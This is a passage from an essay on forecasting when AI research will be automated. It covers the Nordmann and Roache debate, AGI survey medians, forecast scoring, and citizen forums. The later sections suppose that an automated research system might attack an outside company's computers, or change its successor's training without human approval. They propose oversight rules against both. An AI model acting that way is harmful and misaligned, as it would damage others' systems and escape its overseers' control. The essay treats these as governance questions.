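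An AI company could run a similar trial by having an experienced scientist play an automated researcher and answer colleagues through a chat window. The company could then see which decisions the colleagues hand over and how often they check the results. It would learn something useful about its staff, but nothing about whether a machine could do the scientist's job.

### When an "if" disappears

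Students in the Goldsmiths exercise were told to treat projections as facts, and everyone involved knew they were doing so. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticizes writers who do the same thing without noticing. His article on the ethics of nanotechnology, *If and Then* (2007), describes arguments that begin with a possibility, such as "if people could live for centuries", and go on to consequences that seem to demand attention now. By the end, the writer treats the possibility as certain. Nordmann thinks this wastes scarce ethical concern on imaginary problems at the expense of real ones.

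Suppose a writer gives automated AI research a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, and thinks that if it does arrive, there is a 20 per cent chance that it will speed up progress tenfold. The chance of both is 6 per cent. By the chapter on how to govern a tenfold speed-up, both the writer and her readers may have forgotten the two conditions.

Rebecca Roache, another philosopher, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She agrees that ethical concern is a scarce resource, but argues that refusing to discuss unlikely futures would leave people unprepared for some of them. Neglecting these futures is also a choice about where to direct attention, and anyone who makes it should have to defend it by saying what matters most.

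Roache's point is strongest when the stakes are very unequal. A 1 per cent chance of harming ten million people would harm 100,000 people on average, twice as many as a certain harm to 50,000. But if the chance is 0.1 per cent, the average falls to 10,000 and the certain harm is worse. So her argument does not justify ignoring how likely a future is. The two philosophers disagree less than they seem to, because a writer can keep the 6 per cent in mind and still think it deserves a chapter.

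### Asking a panel whether AI research will soon be automated

Nordmann's complaint and Roache's reply both make it important to know how likely a future is, and forecasting panels try to estimate this. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). To count as AGI in the survey, AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

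Anyone who reports that "experts expect AGI in 2050" has dropped an "if" in the way Nordmann describes, because the date assumes that AGI arrives this century. The experts give that an 80 per cent chance, so their answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The figure is approximate because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.

The survey also doesn't quite answer the question about AI research. A system that outdid professionals in every non-physical occupation could do AI research too, so the chance of automated AI research by 2050 should be at least as high as the chance of AGI by then. It could be much higher, since a company may automate research long before it automates law or accountancy. To find out about "soon", the institute would have to ask about a specific event and date. For instance, it could ask whether an outside jury will agree by March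 2028, OpenAI's own target, that an AI system has chosen, carried out and written up a worthwhile research project without help.

Callon and colleagues might object that nobody can describe a future AI system well enough to give it a probability. That seems too strict, because panellists need to agree on what would count as the event but don't need to know how it would come about. A bookmaker can offer odds on the next election before the parties have chosen their candidates, because everyone will know who won.

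A panel's forecasts can also be scored later. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event never happens, a forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.04 and a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.64, which is worse. Scores can reveal a bias that the panel shares. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to treat the 2050 forecast with caution, though doing well on benchmarks is easier than replacing every kind of professional.

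### Asking a forum the same question

Suppose a government held a hybrid forum on the automation of AI research this winter. It might invite engineers from the AI companies, security staff from firms such as Hugging Face, graduate students, people who live near planned data centres and officials who would have to enforce any rules. They would probably begin by arguing about what "automated" means. A student might ask how beginners will learn to do research if machines do all beginners' work, and a security officer might ask who can stop an experiment at three in the morning.

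The participants could then describe several futures. In one, AI systems run the experiments and people choose the questions. In another, a single company's systems do whole projects and the company keeps the results secret. In a third, progress stalls because nobody can check the results fast enough. For each future, the participants would say who is involved, what they depend on and what early signs to look for.

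The forum could also recommend steps that the government can reverse. Companies might have to report every three months how much research their systems do without human review. A named person might have to approve any change that a system proposes to the training of its successor. To avoid what happened with the hepatitis vaccine, both rules could lapse after a year unless the forum met again and renewed them. Some steps, such as publishing a model's weights, would not fit this approach, because a company can't get the weights back once others have copied them.

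This forum would give the government a list of the people affected, several scenarios and some rules to try. It would not tell the government whether the scenario with the secretive company has a 2 per cent or a 40 per cent chance, which could decide whether the approval rule is worth adopting. The panel would supply such numbers, but would not say who should be able to stop an experiment or that students had a stake in the matter. Whoever runs the survey chooses its questions, and if those are the wrong ones, the government could easily mistake precise answers for useful ones.

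A forum also has no influence unless someone with power listens to it. At a meeting Callon attended about the Japanese conference on gene therapy, the legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff called the exercise "a parody of democracy", because no government had asked for it and it was unlikely to lead to a decision. People in power can ignore panels just as easily, but a panel can produce a number that a minister can quote without attending.

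Each method could inform the other. The forum could ask the panel how likely an automated research system is to attack an outside company's computers before 2029 if the approval rule is in force, and how likely if it is not. The gap between the two answers would be the panel's estimate of how much the rule changes that likelihood. The government might adopt the rule because of these forecasts, and then only the forecast that assumed the rule could be checked directly against what happened.
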